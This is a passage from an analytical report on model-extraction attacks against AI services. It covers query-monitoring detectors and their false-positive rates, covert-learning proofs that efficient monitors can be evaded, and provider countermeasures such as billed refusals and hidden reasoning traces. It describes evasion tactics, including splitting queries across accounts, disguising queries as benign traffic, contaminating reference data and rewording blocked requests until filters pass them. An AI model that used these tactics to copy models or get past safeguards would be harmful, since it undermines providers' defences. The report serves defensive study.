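Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that any active-learning algorithm that can make up its own inputs can also be used as an extraction attack, with the same number of queries. They tested this on halfspaces, simple models that divide the possible inputs in two with a flat boundary. The largest had 64 input features, and they copied it very accurately with 900 queries, which cost nine cents at Amazon's price at the time.

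They also considered whether a provider could protect a model by giving wrong answers at random. If each answer is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, a copyist can still recover the right answers with enough queries. Making 40% of answers wrong raised the cost of copying the same model only to $3.65, and would have made the service useless to everyone else. The best active-learning methods they tried failed when the errors depended on the input, but a simpler method that learned from random examples still worked.

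*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that if extraction took as few queries as some papers report, active learning should too, but in practice it takes more. It attributes most of the reported success to data that the attackers already had. An attacker without such data would need more queries, which would give a detector more to analyze.

The queries a copyist learns most from may also be the easiest to notice. An active learner can ask about inputs that would never occur in ordinary use, and the table of 1/*h*² values showed how informative such inputs are to a detector. A copyist that can learn enough from ordinary questions can avoid detection by sending the same traffic as everyone else. Detection might still work against copyists that need to choose their questions carefully.

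### Covert learning

*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows that inference from queries alone can fail. Its motivating example is a biologist who has to run her experiments in public but wants nobody else to learn from them. In the paper's model, a learner sends queries to an unknown function while an observer sees every query and answer. The observer has realistic computing power, meaning that its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

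A covert learning algorithm must meet two conditions. First, with high probability, the learner must end up with a model close to the best in its chosen class. Second, there must be a simulator, a program with access only to random examples of the function, that can produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer could tell from the real one. Watching the learner therefore gives such an observer nothing useful beyond some random examples.

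The proofs depend on the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise. A parity function takes a string of ones and zeros and returns whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even. Finding those positions from random examples is easy if every answer is correct. Cryptographers believe, though nobody has proved, that no efficient method exists when some answers are wrong.

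Canetti and Karchmer construct covert learning algorithms for three tasks. The first is learning noisy parity functions, which they assume is hard even with little noise. The second is finding a function's large low-degree Fourier coefficients, which measure how closely the function agrees with parities of only a few positions. The third is learning polynomial-size decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests. For the last two tasks, they assume that the standard noisy parity problem is hard even for algorithms allowed much more than polynomial time.

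They point out that this undermines defences based on monitoring queries. An efficient monitor that usually admitted a customer sending the simulator's random queries but usually stopped the covert learner could be used to tell the two records apart, which the proof rules out if the assumption holds. Unlike the two companies with identical requests, the covert learner may send traffic that differs from random traffic. A monitor with unlimited computing power might find the difference, but a practical one could not.

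An observational defence watches a customer's queries to decide whether the customer is copying the model. It is provably secure if it comes with a mathematical guarantee that copyists cannot get past it. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) shows that, for the decision trees that Canetti and Karchmer cover, no efficient observational defence can be provably secure and also freely serve customers who send random inputs, unless the assumption about noisy parities is false.

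The result shows that some algorithm can escape an efficient monitor, not that every practical attack is undetectable. Someone who copies a model with ordinary distillation prompts is not running that algorithm. The proofs also don't cover large language models, which produce text and are far more complicated than these decision trees. "Efficient" describes how the required resources grow as problems get larger, so it leaves open whether a covert attack on a particular model would be practical.

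The innocent traffic in the proofs consists of random inputs, but real customers send invoices, emails and computer code. If a provider's legitimate customers never send random strings, it can refuse such strings without losing much business, and the argument about the monitor no longer applies.

Finally, the monitor has access only to queries and answers, while providers have other evidence. In one of Khilar's tests, an analysis of queries found 96% to 100% of a campaign's accounts when 30% of them had already been identified. The test made detection easier by setting its thresholds with hindsight and assuming that the campaign's size was known, but it suggests that queries can be much more useful once a provider has identified some of the accounts.

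## Controlled experiments: how well detectors separate the two groups

Researchers test a detector by sending known extraction attacks and simulated customer traffic to a model of their own, then counting how much of each the detector flags. Between 2017 and 2023 they mostly did this with small classifiers, which sort images or records into categories. The detectors from that period are now mainly of historical interest, but later ones reuse their ideas, and the experiments give some indication of which customers a detector is likely to flag by mistake.

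An attacker needs images to send to an image classifier in order to copy it. Attackers who have a few suitable images can repeatedly alter them slightly to find where the model's answer changes, and those who have none can generate them with a program. The KnockoffNets attack instead sends a large collection of existing images. These methods produce different patterns of queries, so a detector's results depend heavily on which attacks its designers tested.

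### How much a customer could have learned

In 2017, Kesarwani and colleagues designed an extraction monitor for decision trees. It estimates how much of a model a customer could rebuild from the answers received so far.

In their first method, the monitor trains its own tree on the customer's queries and answers. It then checks how well this tree sorts a validation set, a sample of records with known categories that the model's owner supplies. The measure is information gain:

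gain = *H*(*S*) − Σ (|*S*ₗ| / |*S*|) × *H*(*S*ₗ)

*S* is the validation set and *S*ₗ is the part of it that the tree sorts into group *l*. *H* is entropy, which is zero when all records in a set belong to one category and rises as the categories become more mixed. The "extraction status" is the gain of the customer's tree divided by the gain of the original tree. If the original tree reduces entropy by 1.5 and the customer's tree reduces it by 0.9, the status is 60%.

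The second method measures coverage and needs much less storage. Each group in a decision tree corresponds to a region of possible inputs, such as people aged 30 to 50 who earn $40,000 to $80,000. For each customer, the monitor stores only the lowest and highest age and income among the queries that fell in that region, and calculates how much of the region those ranges cover. It combines the results, giving more weight to common categories.

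Kesarwani and colleagues simulated only attackers, so their experiments give no false-positive rate. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *PRADA* that it might be high, because a legitimate customer's queries can also cover much of the input space. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) later tried the information-gain approach on image classifiers in *FDINet*. It gave high readings for benign customers and low ones for two attacks that used generated images.

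Even an accurate monitor of this kind could not tell apart the two companies that analysed the same complaints, because both collected enough answers to train a copy of the model.

### Distances between queries

For each new image a customer submits, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest of that customer's earlier images that the model put in the same category. Juuti and colleagues expected an ordinary customer's distances to roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Someone copying the model by altering images in fixed-size steps keeps producing the same few distances.

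Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards the outliers and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a normal distribution. PRADA raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a model that read handwritten digits and another that recognised German traffic signs. They simulated 30 ordinary customers, each sending 6,000 randomly chosen images. At the thresholds they reported in detail, between 0.0% and 0.6% of 50-query blocks set off a false alarm. On the digit model, PRADA detected one attack after 120 queries, but detected another that began with random inputs only after 5,560.

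The 0.6% false-alarm rate is per block, and a customer with 6,000 queries has 120 blocks. If the errors were independent, about half of such customers would set off at least one alarm.

Juuti and colleagues also simulated a more realistic customer, a self-driving car that sends 30 pictures of the same road sign as it approaches. These pictures are close to each other and far from those of the next sign, so the distances do not form a bell curve. At the threshold they needed to catch the hardest attack on the traffic-sign model, PRADA raised many false alarms for the car, and they concluded that it might not be reliable everywhere.

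SEAT (2021) looks for pairs of similar queries in the same account. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes it as a similarity encoder, a neural network trained to recognise queries that resemble each other in ways typical of extraction. According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT originally flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts across 13 image sets. Attackers who adapted to it could still succeed, but needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

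PRADA and SEAT are both weaker against attackers who copy a model using unaltered images, as KnockoffNets does. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA relies on attackers mixing queries from clearly different sources, such as when they combine real images with altered ones. KnockoffNets doesn't necessarily produce that pattern. When Yao and colleagues tested PRADA on batches of 500 queries, it caught 97% to 100% of the batches of altered images but at most 28% of those from KnockoffNets. SEAT caught between 0% and 65% of the KnockoffNets batches, depending on the task.

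Yao and colleagues compared these systems with their own detector, and some of their tests were harsh. They reported that PRADA detected no attacks in batches of 50 queries, but it needs more than 100 distances before it starts checking for them. Its false-positive rates on the larger batches are more worrying. They ranged from 1% for skin-cancer images to 36% for everyday objects.

### Distance from familiar data

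Three other systems compare queries with the model's own training data. VarDetect, which Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, reduces each image to 32 numbers. Its designers trained it to put the model's training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another. VarDetect keeps each customer's latest 100 queries and uses maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far they lie, as a group, from the training images. Liu and colleagues later applied the same measure to text.

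Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on two kinds of benign customer. The first sent images like those in the training data, and the second sent images from related categories absent from that data, such as other kinds of traffic sign. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, VarDetect caught all three main attacks on all three image tasks and flagged neither customer. At 0.25, it flagged the second customer on two tasks. At 1.0, on two tasks it missed the attacker who sent unrelated photographs. The results show only whether each kind of traffic set off an alarm, so they do not give a false-positive rate.

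A detector can identify an attacker too late to stop them from copying the model. When VarDetect blocked attackers at a threshold of 0.25, an attacker who sent unrelated photographs to a clothing classifier got a copy that was 12% accurate, down from 81% without the defence. An attacker who sent altered images of real clothing still got 76%, down from 85%, probably because real images are so useful for training that a short attack was enough.

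FDINet uses the calculations inside the model. An image classifier processes an image in layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers called features. For each category, Yao and colleagues chose training images that the model recognised with high confidence. They then measured how far a query's features lay from those of each chosen image, at each of five layers:

distance = ‖*F*ₗ(*x*) − *F*ₗ(*a*ⱼ)‖

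Here *F*ₗ(*x*) is the features of query *x* at layer *l*, and *a*ⱼ is the *j*th chosen image in the category the model assigned to *x*. With 100 chosen images, this gives 500 distances per query. A small neural network learned to separate the distances of training images from those of outside images, and FDINet averaged the network's outputs over a batch.

Across four image tasks and six attacks, FDINet caught 80% to 100% of attack batches of 50 queries and flagged at most 4.1% of benign ones. With batches of 500 queries, the detection rate stayed in the same range and the false-positive rate fell to zero. On the 50-query batches, FDINet did worst when the attacker's images overlapped with the model's training data.

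The choice of outside images probably made detection easier. In three of the four tasks, Yao and colleagues took them from the same collections used by the attackers who sent existing images, although no image appeared in both sets. A real provider would not know which collection an attacker would use.

*SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using no outside images. The detector hides parts of each query image and uses a neural network to fill in the gaps. This network has learned only from the model's own training data, so it reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, and a large reconstruction error is a warning sign.

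The network does well on slightly altered versions of familiar images, so Xie and colleagues added a second classifier, which they trained on reconstructed images. On altered images, its answers tend to differ from the original model's. The score combines both checks:

*S*(*x*) = α‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + (1 − α)‖*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x̂*)‖²

In this formula, *x̂* is the reconstructed image, *F* is the original model, *G* is the second classifier and α sets the balance between the two parts. A provider can refuse queries with high scores, or make the customer's computer solve a puzzle first, with harder puzzles for higher scores. Xie and colleagues found that SAME did better than earlier detectors in tests on images of digits and small photographs.

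VarDetect, FDINet and SAME all treat unfamiliar data as a sign of copying, so they have difficulty detecting a copyist whose data is close to the model's training data. Natural images are hard to flag even when they come from a different source. According to Pal and colleagues, the defense in Atli and colleagues (2019) works against attackers who send natural images only under the unrealistic assumption that the provider has the attacker's dataset.

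An honest customer with unusual data can look like an attacker. In the PRADA experiments, some benign customers sent the digit model handwritten digits from a different collection, from the US Postal Service. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the attacker sent a digit model handwritten digits from a different collection. A detector that relies only on where the digits come from will therefore misclassify one of these two cases.

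### Attacks spread over several accounts

PRADA, SEAT and VarDetect analyze each account's queries separately, so someone copying a model can evade them by spreading queries across enough accounts. The 2017 monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues can combine accounts. In their test, ten simulated attackers sent 1,000 queries each. The monitor's coverage-based estimate of how much of the model had been extracted was 28% for one attacker, 51% for three working together and 69% for five.

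Checking every group of five takes 252 trials with ten customers, but would take more than 8 trillion with 1,000. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore used a shortcut. The monitor starts with the customer who has learned the most and keeps adding whoever increases the group's total most. Finding a group of five among 1,000 customers this way takes 4,990 trials.

All ten users in the experiment were attackers, so the monitor never had to tell them apart from honest customers. In a real service, the five customers who together had learned most about a model might be five large companies in different industries.

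FDINet compared accounts in pairs and flagged two as colluding if a statistical test found no significant difference between their feature distances. Yao and colleagues simulated a service with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of them colluding, and reported an accuracy of more than 91%.

The 91% figure is hard to interpret because it could cover all pairs of accounts or only the colluding pairs. If it covers all pairs, it is lower than the roughly 96% that a rule that never found collusion would score, since 20 colluding accounts make up only 190 of the 4,950 pairs. If it covers only the colluding pairs, it leaves out false alarms, which two unrelated labelling firms with similar documents could easily cause. Each simulated client also sent 50,000 queries, while the accounts in the three campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges.

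SAME keeps no history. An image gets the same score whichever account sends it, so someone copying the model gains nothing by splitting the queries across accounts. But SAME cannot add up weak evidence over many queries, and an ordinary customer who sends many images has more chances of being flagged by mistake.

### Comparing windows of text

People copying a language model can send it ordinary text, so single queries are hard to judge. Liu and colleagues' detector classifies windows of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account or from many, as when a proxy network mixes its customers' traffic.

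First, a sentence encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for queries of similar meaning. A function called a kernel, written *k*, then scores the similarity of any two queries, from close to 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. To get the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the detector takes the average similarity within the new window, adds the average similarity within a batch of past benign traffic, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two:

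MMD² = (1 / *m*(*m* − 1)) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + (1 / *n*(*n* − 1)) Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − (2 / *mn*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

The new window contains *m* queries, written *x*, and the benign batch contains *n*, written *y*. The first two sums don't compare any query with itself. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the window, 0.5 within the benign batch and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

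Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using benign traffic alone. They calculated the discrepancy for 1,000 pairs of benign batches and put the threshold at the 95th percentile. The detector compares each new window with 20 benign batches and averages the results. Averaging reduced the false-positive rate from 5.3% with a single comparison, about the 5% the threshold would suggest, to 0.3% with five.

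The tests covered 14 pairings of an attack with a set of benign queries. One pairing compared an attack that used medical questions with medical conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. The tests also ran several older methods, adapted to the same text and windows, including Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure of how far queries lie from the centre of benign traffic, and CAP, a 2026 defence for language models.

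| Detector | Benign windows flagged | Detected when attackers supply 5% of the traffic | Detected at 10% | Detected at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100.0% |
| CAP, adapted | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 95.4% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

MMD also caught every window in which attackers supplied a quarter or half of the queries. Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it flagged one benign window in seven. MMD's 0.3% false-alarm rate amounts to about six false alarms in 2,100 benign windows. These windows were not independent trials, because some pairings shared the same benign text and Liu and colleagues drew windows repeatedly from the same pools. Even if the rate held in practice, a provider checking a million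 windows would get about 3,000 false alarms, which could easily outnumber the correct detections if attacks were rare.

The older systems did much worse in their original form. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign text streams and 49.0% of attack streams, so its alarms did not help identify attackers. SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attackers. One reason is that both systems look for deviations in only one direction, while extraction text can deviate in either. The adapted versions in the table flag both unusually high and unusually low scores.

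The comparison is a little unfair to CAP, because Kulkarni, Boenisch and Dziedzic designed it to alter a model's outputs rather than to detect attackers. CAP estimates how much of the range of possible inputs a customer has covered, much as the 2017 monitor did, and uses that estimate to decide how to alter the answers. Liu and colleagues cite original results in which CAP cut the accuracy of attackers' copies from between 86% and 94% to between 51% and 53%, while legitimate users still got 79% to 88% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues used CAP's coverage score only for detection, without adapting it to their own windows, it caught 21.4% of attackers and flagged 1.9% of benign traffic.

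### What the averages hide

When the attacker sent 5% of the queries in a 1,500-query window, or 75 queries, the detection rate averaged 59.0% across the 14 pairings, but it was 100% for two pairings and 4% for two others. In the two hardest pairings, the attacker sent text from Wikipedia and the benign customers sent questions from public reading tests. When the attacker's share rose to 10%, MMD caught 61% and 51% of the windows in these two pairings, well below the average of 93.7%.

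In one of the easiest pairings, the benign traffic consisted of questions from SQuAD, a public reading test, and the attacker put the same kind of questions into a fixed template. MMD flagged all of these windows, even when the attacker supplied just 5% of the traffic. It was probably detecting the template. That makes this pairing the most troubling for legitimate customers, because those who use a fixed template, like the labelling firm described earlier, could be flagged too.

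Detection also depends on the number of queries in each window. In a smaller test with five pairings, MMD detected 74.4% of windows with a 5% attacker share when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100. An average account in the campaigns that Anthropic described would fill less than half of a 1,500-query window, so a provider would need to combine queries from multiple accounts.

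A provider could also lower the threshold. Moving it from the 95th percentile to the 90th raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 0.0% to 1.6%. The detector takes only about 1.3 seconds to run per window on the researchers' equipment.

The choice of sentence encoder made less difference. Across five encoders, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.3% to 1.7%. Detection ranged from 91% to 100% at a 10% attacker share and from 52% to 72% at a 5% share.

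### Attackers who adapt, and references that contain attacks

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector and chose queries that looked more like benign traffic. The target was a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. At a 5% attacker share, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one method of choosing queries and to 78% with another. At 10% and above, the detector still caught every window.

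The disguise lowered the accuracy of the attackers' copies from 76% to about 67%. Guessing would be right about half the time on this task, so the copies lost roughly a third of their advantage over guessing. This is encouraging, but it comes from two methods on one simple task. Liu and colleagues expect that stronger attackers could do better, and an attacker who wants to copy a language model's general abilities has far more ordinary-looking questions to choose from.

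Contaminated reference data was a more serious problem. The method assumes that the provider's past traffic is benign, so Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into it and set the threshold again.

| Attack queries in the reference data | Benign windows flagged | Detected at a 5% attacker share | Detected at a 10% attacker share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
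| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 10% of the reference data came from attackers, the detector flagged nearly all the clean windows and none of the windows in which attackers supplied 10% of the traffic. This happened because the windows with attacker traffic had the same mixture as the reference data, while the clean windows differed from it.

A provider would probably notice if most of its traffic suddenly set off alarms. Contamination of 1% would be easier to miss, because it cut detection of the most diluted attacks by almost half without changing the false-positive rate. Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from rule-breakers suggests that a large provider cannot assume its old traffic is clean. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a trusted set of benign queries and controlling what goes into later updates.

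### Who stands in for the ordinary customer

A false-positive rate depends on which customers a researcher counts as benign. In the PRADA experiments, most of the benign customers sent random images from a public collection. Liu and colleagues used film reviews, news articles, social media posts and reading-test questions as benign queries. Of their 14 benign sources (counted by pairing), only the WildChat conversations came from people using a chatbot, and they kept only those on medical topics.

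None of these experiments includes a paying customer who labels millions of records or runs large evaluations of a language model. The 0.3% rate for film reviews and test questions is therefore weak evidence about how often the detector would flag a labelling firm.

Liu and colleagues' pairings also make the task easier because the reference data and the benign windows came from the same narrow source. A customer who sent film reviews was compared only with other film reviews. A real provider's traffic is far more varied, so specialised customers who differ from the average become a problem again. Combining many accounts in each window would help, but a large customer submitting a big batch could still supply much of a window.

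The few tests with customers who are harder to classify suggest that detectors can mistake ordinary use for an attack. PRADA had trouble with a car photographing road signs, and VarDetect flagged customers who sent unfamiliar categories of image when its threshold was low. Khilar's groups of accounts, described earlier, also caused false alarms.

A better test would compare copyists with legitimate customers who send similar amounts of traffic for similar tasks, and report how many accounts the detector flagged over several months. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover the full range of production traffic and that a real provider could also use timestamps and account details. Outside researchers can simulate a labelling firm, but they would need a provider's help to find out how many of its customers behave like one.

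## What copying costs the attacker, and how a provider can raise the price

Copying the simplest commercial models used to cost less than a dollar. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied four models they had set up as targets on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services. Each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. The attacks took between 650 and 4,013 queries and at most 35 minutes each.

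BigML's lowest rate was between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the customer's subscription, so the longest attack would have cost between $0.40 and $20. At Amazon's price of $0.10 per 1,000 queries, the larger of the two Amazon attacks would have cost about $0.15. A customer who needed many thousands of predictions could therefore save money by copying the model and running the copy for free.

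Tramèr and colleagues also tested making copying more expensive by returning only the model's predicted label, without its probability. For some kinds of model, the attacker then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but even a hundredfold increase would raise the cost of a 15-cent attack to only $15.

Language models cost more to copy, though early ones cost only a little more. *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on models built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Copying a model that judged whether film reviews were positive took 67,349 queries, which the paper priced at about $62. Copying a model that answered questions about a passage of text took 87,599 queries and about $115. The original question-answering model scored 90.6 out of 100 on a standard test. The copy scored 86.1 when the attackers used passages from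 Wikipedia and 79.1 when they used strings of random words.

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) did the same to commercial translation systems in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. Their copies came within 0.6 points of three such systems on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted some of the models' parameters directly. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a large matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores follow a pattern that lets an attacker work out the matrix after collecting enough of them. For under $20, they recovered the matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They estimated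 that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The matrix is only a small part of a model and can't answer questions by itself. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after hearing of the attack.

### The bill for a frontier model

Copying the abilities of a leading model takes far more text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, estimated the amount collected in two of the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them.

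Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as the previous version, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. At those prices, Lambert's range would cost $0.75 million to $2 million if every token was input, and $3.75 million to $10 million if every token was output. The real bill may have been lower, because Lambert notes that Anthropic did not say whether the traffic came through its API, its chat app or its coding tool, and subscribers to the last two pay a flat fee.

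If the exchanges were as long as Lambert's, an average account in these campaigns would have spent at most $170 to $420, rather than the $19 estimated earlier for short summaries. Even $420 is under Anthropic's current monthly spending limit for a new customer.

Most of this text would go into the later stages of training, which refine a model that already handles language. The US think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation can also supply text for the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of writing. That would be much harder to afford, because this stage could plausibly take ten trillion tokens of output, which would cost $250 million at the same price.

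### How much the data helps

Lambert thinks 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of example answers in one stage of its training, and he considers ten times that amount very reasonable. He thinks the 150,000 exchanges in the third campaign, which Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, would have had a negligible effect on the company's next model.

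But he doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese laboratories' progress, partly because the answers are hard to use well. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student model worse, so anyone copying a model has to experiment before the data helps.

Lambert's other reason is the growing role of reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts at a task, and Claude can't generate those for it. A laboratory therefore still needs its own chips and engineering, however many answers it buys. Lambert expects distillation to help most with skills that a laboratory doesn't yet have a way to train.

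Anthropic, by contrast, argues that the laboratories' advances depend in significant part on abilities extracted from American models. It made this argument in support of export controls on chips, and the argument helps that case by offering another explanation for progress that might otherwise suggest the controls had failed. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the Claude data, which only the laboratories can do.

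Lambert's account explains why a modest price rise might not deter attackers. He describes API access as a shortcut to more computing power for laboratories that have money but can't get enough chips. Such a buyer has no spare machines, so it isn't comparing Anthropic's price with the cost of running its own. It may be willing to pay several times the list price.

### The price of one usable answer

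A provider can raise the copyist's costs without changing the list price, by blocking requests and closing accounts. The effect on each usable answer is:

cost = *i* + *o* + [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × *f* × *i* + *a* / *L*

Here *i* is the cost of the input and *o* is the cost of the output. *b* is the share of the copyist's requests that the provider blocks, and *f* is 1 if the provider charges for blocked requests and 0 otherwise. *a* is the price of an account, including any cost of registering it and paying through it, and *L* is the number of usable answers the account yields before the provider bans it.

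The fraction *b* / (1 − *b*) is the average number of blocked requests per usable answer. If the provider blocks 90% of requests, the copyist makes nine blocked requests on average for each answer. The copyist pays only for the input of a blocked request, since there is no output.

Take an input cost of 0.5 cents and an output cost of 4.5 cents. At the prices of Claude Opus 5.5, this buys 1,250 tokens of input and 2,250 of output. Leaving account costs aside, the formula gives:

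| Share of requests blocked | Blocked requests per usable answer | Cost if blocked requests are free | Cost if they are billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| 50% | 1 | 5 cents | 5.5 cents |
| 90% | 9 | 5 cents | 9.5 cents |
| 99% | 99 | 5 cents | 54.5 cents |

Billing makes little difference until the filter is very good. At a 90% block rate, the cost less than doubles, but at 99% it rises almost elevenfold, from $50,000 to $545,000 for a million usable answers. That would hurt a small company, but a laboratory that has already spent millions of dollars on such data could probably still pay it.

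The weakest part of the model is the formula's assumption that the copyist retries every blocked request and that each retry has the same chance of getting through, regardless of earlier attempts. A filter usually treats the same text the same way, so the copyist has to reword the request, and a wording that works once may work again. If it takes 1,000 blocked attempts to find such a wording, the search costs $5. The copyist pays that once and can then collect a million answers at the normal price. Billing adds much more to the copyist's costs if the provider keeps updating its filters, because the copyist then has to keep searching for new wordings.

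The block rate also differs from the overall fall in extraction, which Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts at around 90 to 99 percent. That fall reflects all of Anthropic's measures together, and part of it may be due to copyists giving up.

### Anthropic's charge for refusals

Anthropic began applying the billing term on 24 September 2026. Its newer models come with classifiers, programs that check requests and can stop an answer. *Refusals and fallback* lists the kinds of request the classifiers screen for, and which refusals the customer pays for when a classifier blocks the request before any output.

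| What the classifier suspects | Does the customer pay? |
|---|---|
| Help with biological harm | Yes |
| Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| An attempt to get the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| Help with cyber harm | No |
| Another breach of the usage policy | No |
| No named category | No |

Two of the three billed categories directly concern copying. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* likewise describes the aim as making repeated extraction attempts more expensive.

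The other categories stay free because Anthropic bills only where it measures few false positives. It warns that harmless security work can set off the cyber filter, but it gives similar warnings for biology and machine learning, so the difference is presumably how often this happens. The list of billed categories may change as Anthropic takes new measurements.

If a block interrupts an answer, the customer pays for the input and any output already received, in every category. All blocked requests also count towards the customer's rate limit, which could matter to an attacker as much as the monetary cost. At a 99% block rate, getting a million answers takes 100 million requests, which would need a lot of time or many accounts.

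The charge is small for an honest customer with average luck. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that applies to requests, a customer who sends a million requests at the prices in the example would pay for at most 1,000 wrong refusals, adding at most $5 to a bill of about $50,000. But like other false blocks, these refusals may all fall on a few unlucky customers.

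The charge also does nothing to stop someone from copying a model with requests that look harmless. Anthropic still lets customers ask for a short explanation of an answer, so the company that trained a rival model on labelled complaints would probably never have a request refused.

Blocking also costs the provider money. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it has given up several trillion tokens of paid traffic trying to stop these campaigns. At Claude Opus 5.5's current prices, a trillion tokens would be worth $4 million as input or $20 million as output. Even five trillion output tokens would come to $100 million, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

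### Charging in computing time

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) proposed making customers' computers solve a puzzle before the customers can read an answer. The computer has to find a number that, when combined with a given message and run through a standard scrambling function, gives a result starting with a set number of binary zeros. Trial and error is the only known way to find one, and each extra zero doubles the expected work. The provider can check the solution almost instantly.

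The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the query reveals about the model. To measure this, Dziedzic and colleagues used a method from differential privacy, the mathematical study of how much an answer reveals about the data behind it. The provider splits its training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and compares the models' answers to the query. The puzzle is easy when nearly all of the models agree and gets harder as they disagree, because disagreement means the answer reveals more about individual parts of the data.

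In tests on image classifiers, queries took ordinary users up to twice as long as before, while attackers' computing effort rose by up to 100 times. If a query normally takes one second, an ordinary user would wait up to two seconds. An attacker facing the largest increase would need 100 seconds per query, so a million queries would take one machine more than three years.

But a hundred machines could do the same work in 12 days, and a company that trains large models has far more than that. The puzzle also wastes electricity without earning the provider anything.

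The larger problem, which detectors of unusual images share, is that a copyist with ordinary data gets easy puzzles and an honest customer with unusual data gets hard ones. Giving an honest customer hard puzzles does less harm than closing their account, which is the main advantage of varying the difficulty, but a customer with a million unusual records to process would still notice.

### Answers that teach less

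A provider can also make each answer less useful for training without changing the price. Wallace and colleagues did this with their translation systems by slightly changing the translations in ways meant to mislead a student model. This made the copies worse, but it also somewhat reduced the original's quality and speed.

Reasoning traces are the main target for attackers copying current language models. OpenAI shows customers at most a summary of them. Interconnects suggests that Google probably stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation.

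Anthropic measured how much an attacker loses by copying a model from summaries of its reasoning instead of the full text. It trained one student model on full reasoning and another on summaries, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. The student trained on full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems, while the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%.

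This is a substantial difference, but a model that solves 71.8% of these problems is still useful. A copyist can buy answers with summaries at the ordinary 5 cents each, without risking a refusal. The higher prices in the cost table apply only to copyists who insist on the full traces, and the extra money buys them the last 8.6 points.

A similar experiment at OpenAI suggests that the advantage can shrink further. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how researchers trained separate versions of the same student model. One version learned from what a user normally sees, which includes final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of software tools. Another learned from the exact reasoning traces. The tasks involved programming and defensive cybersecurity.

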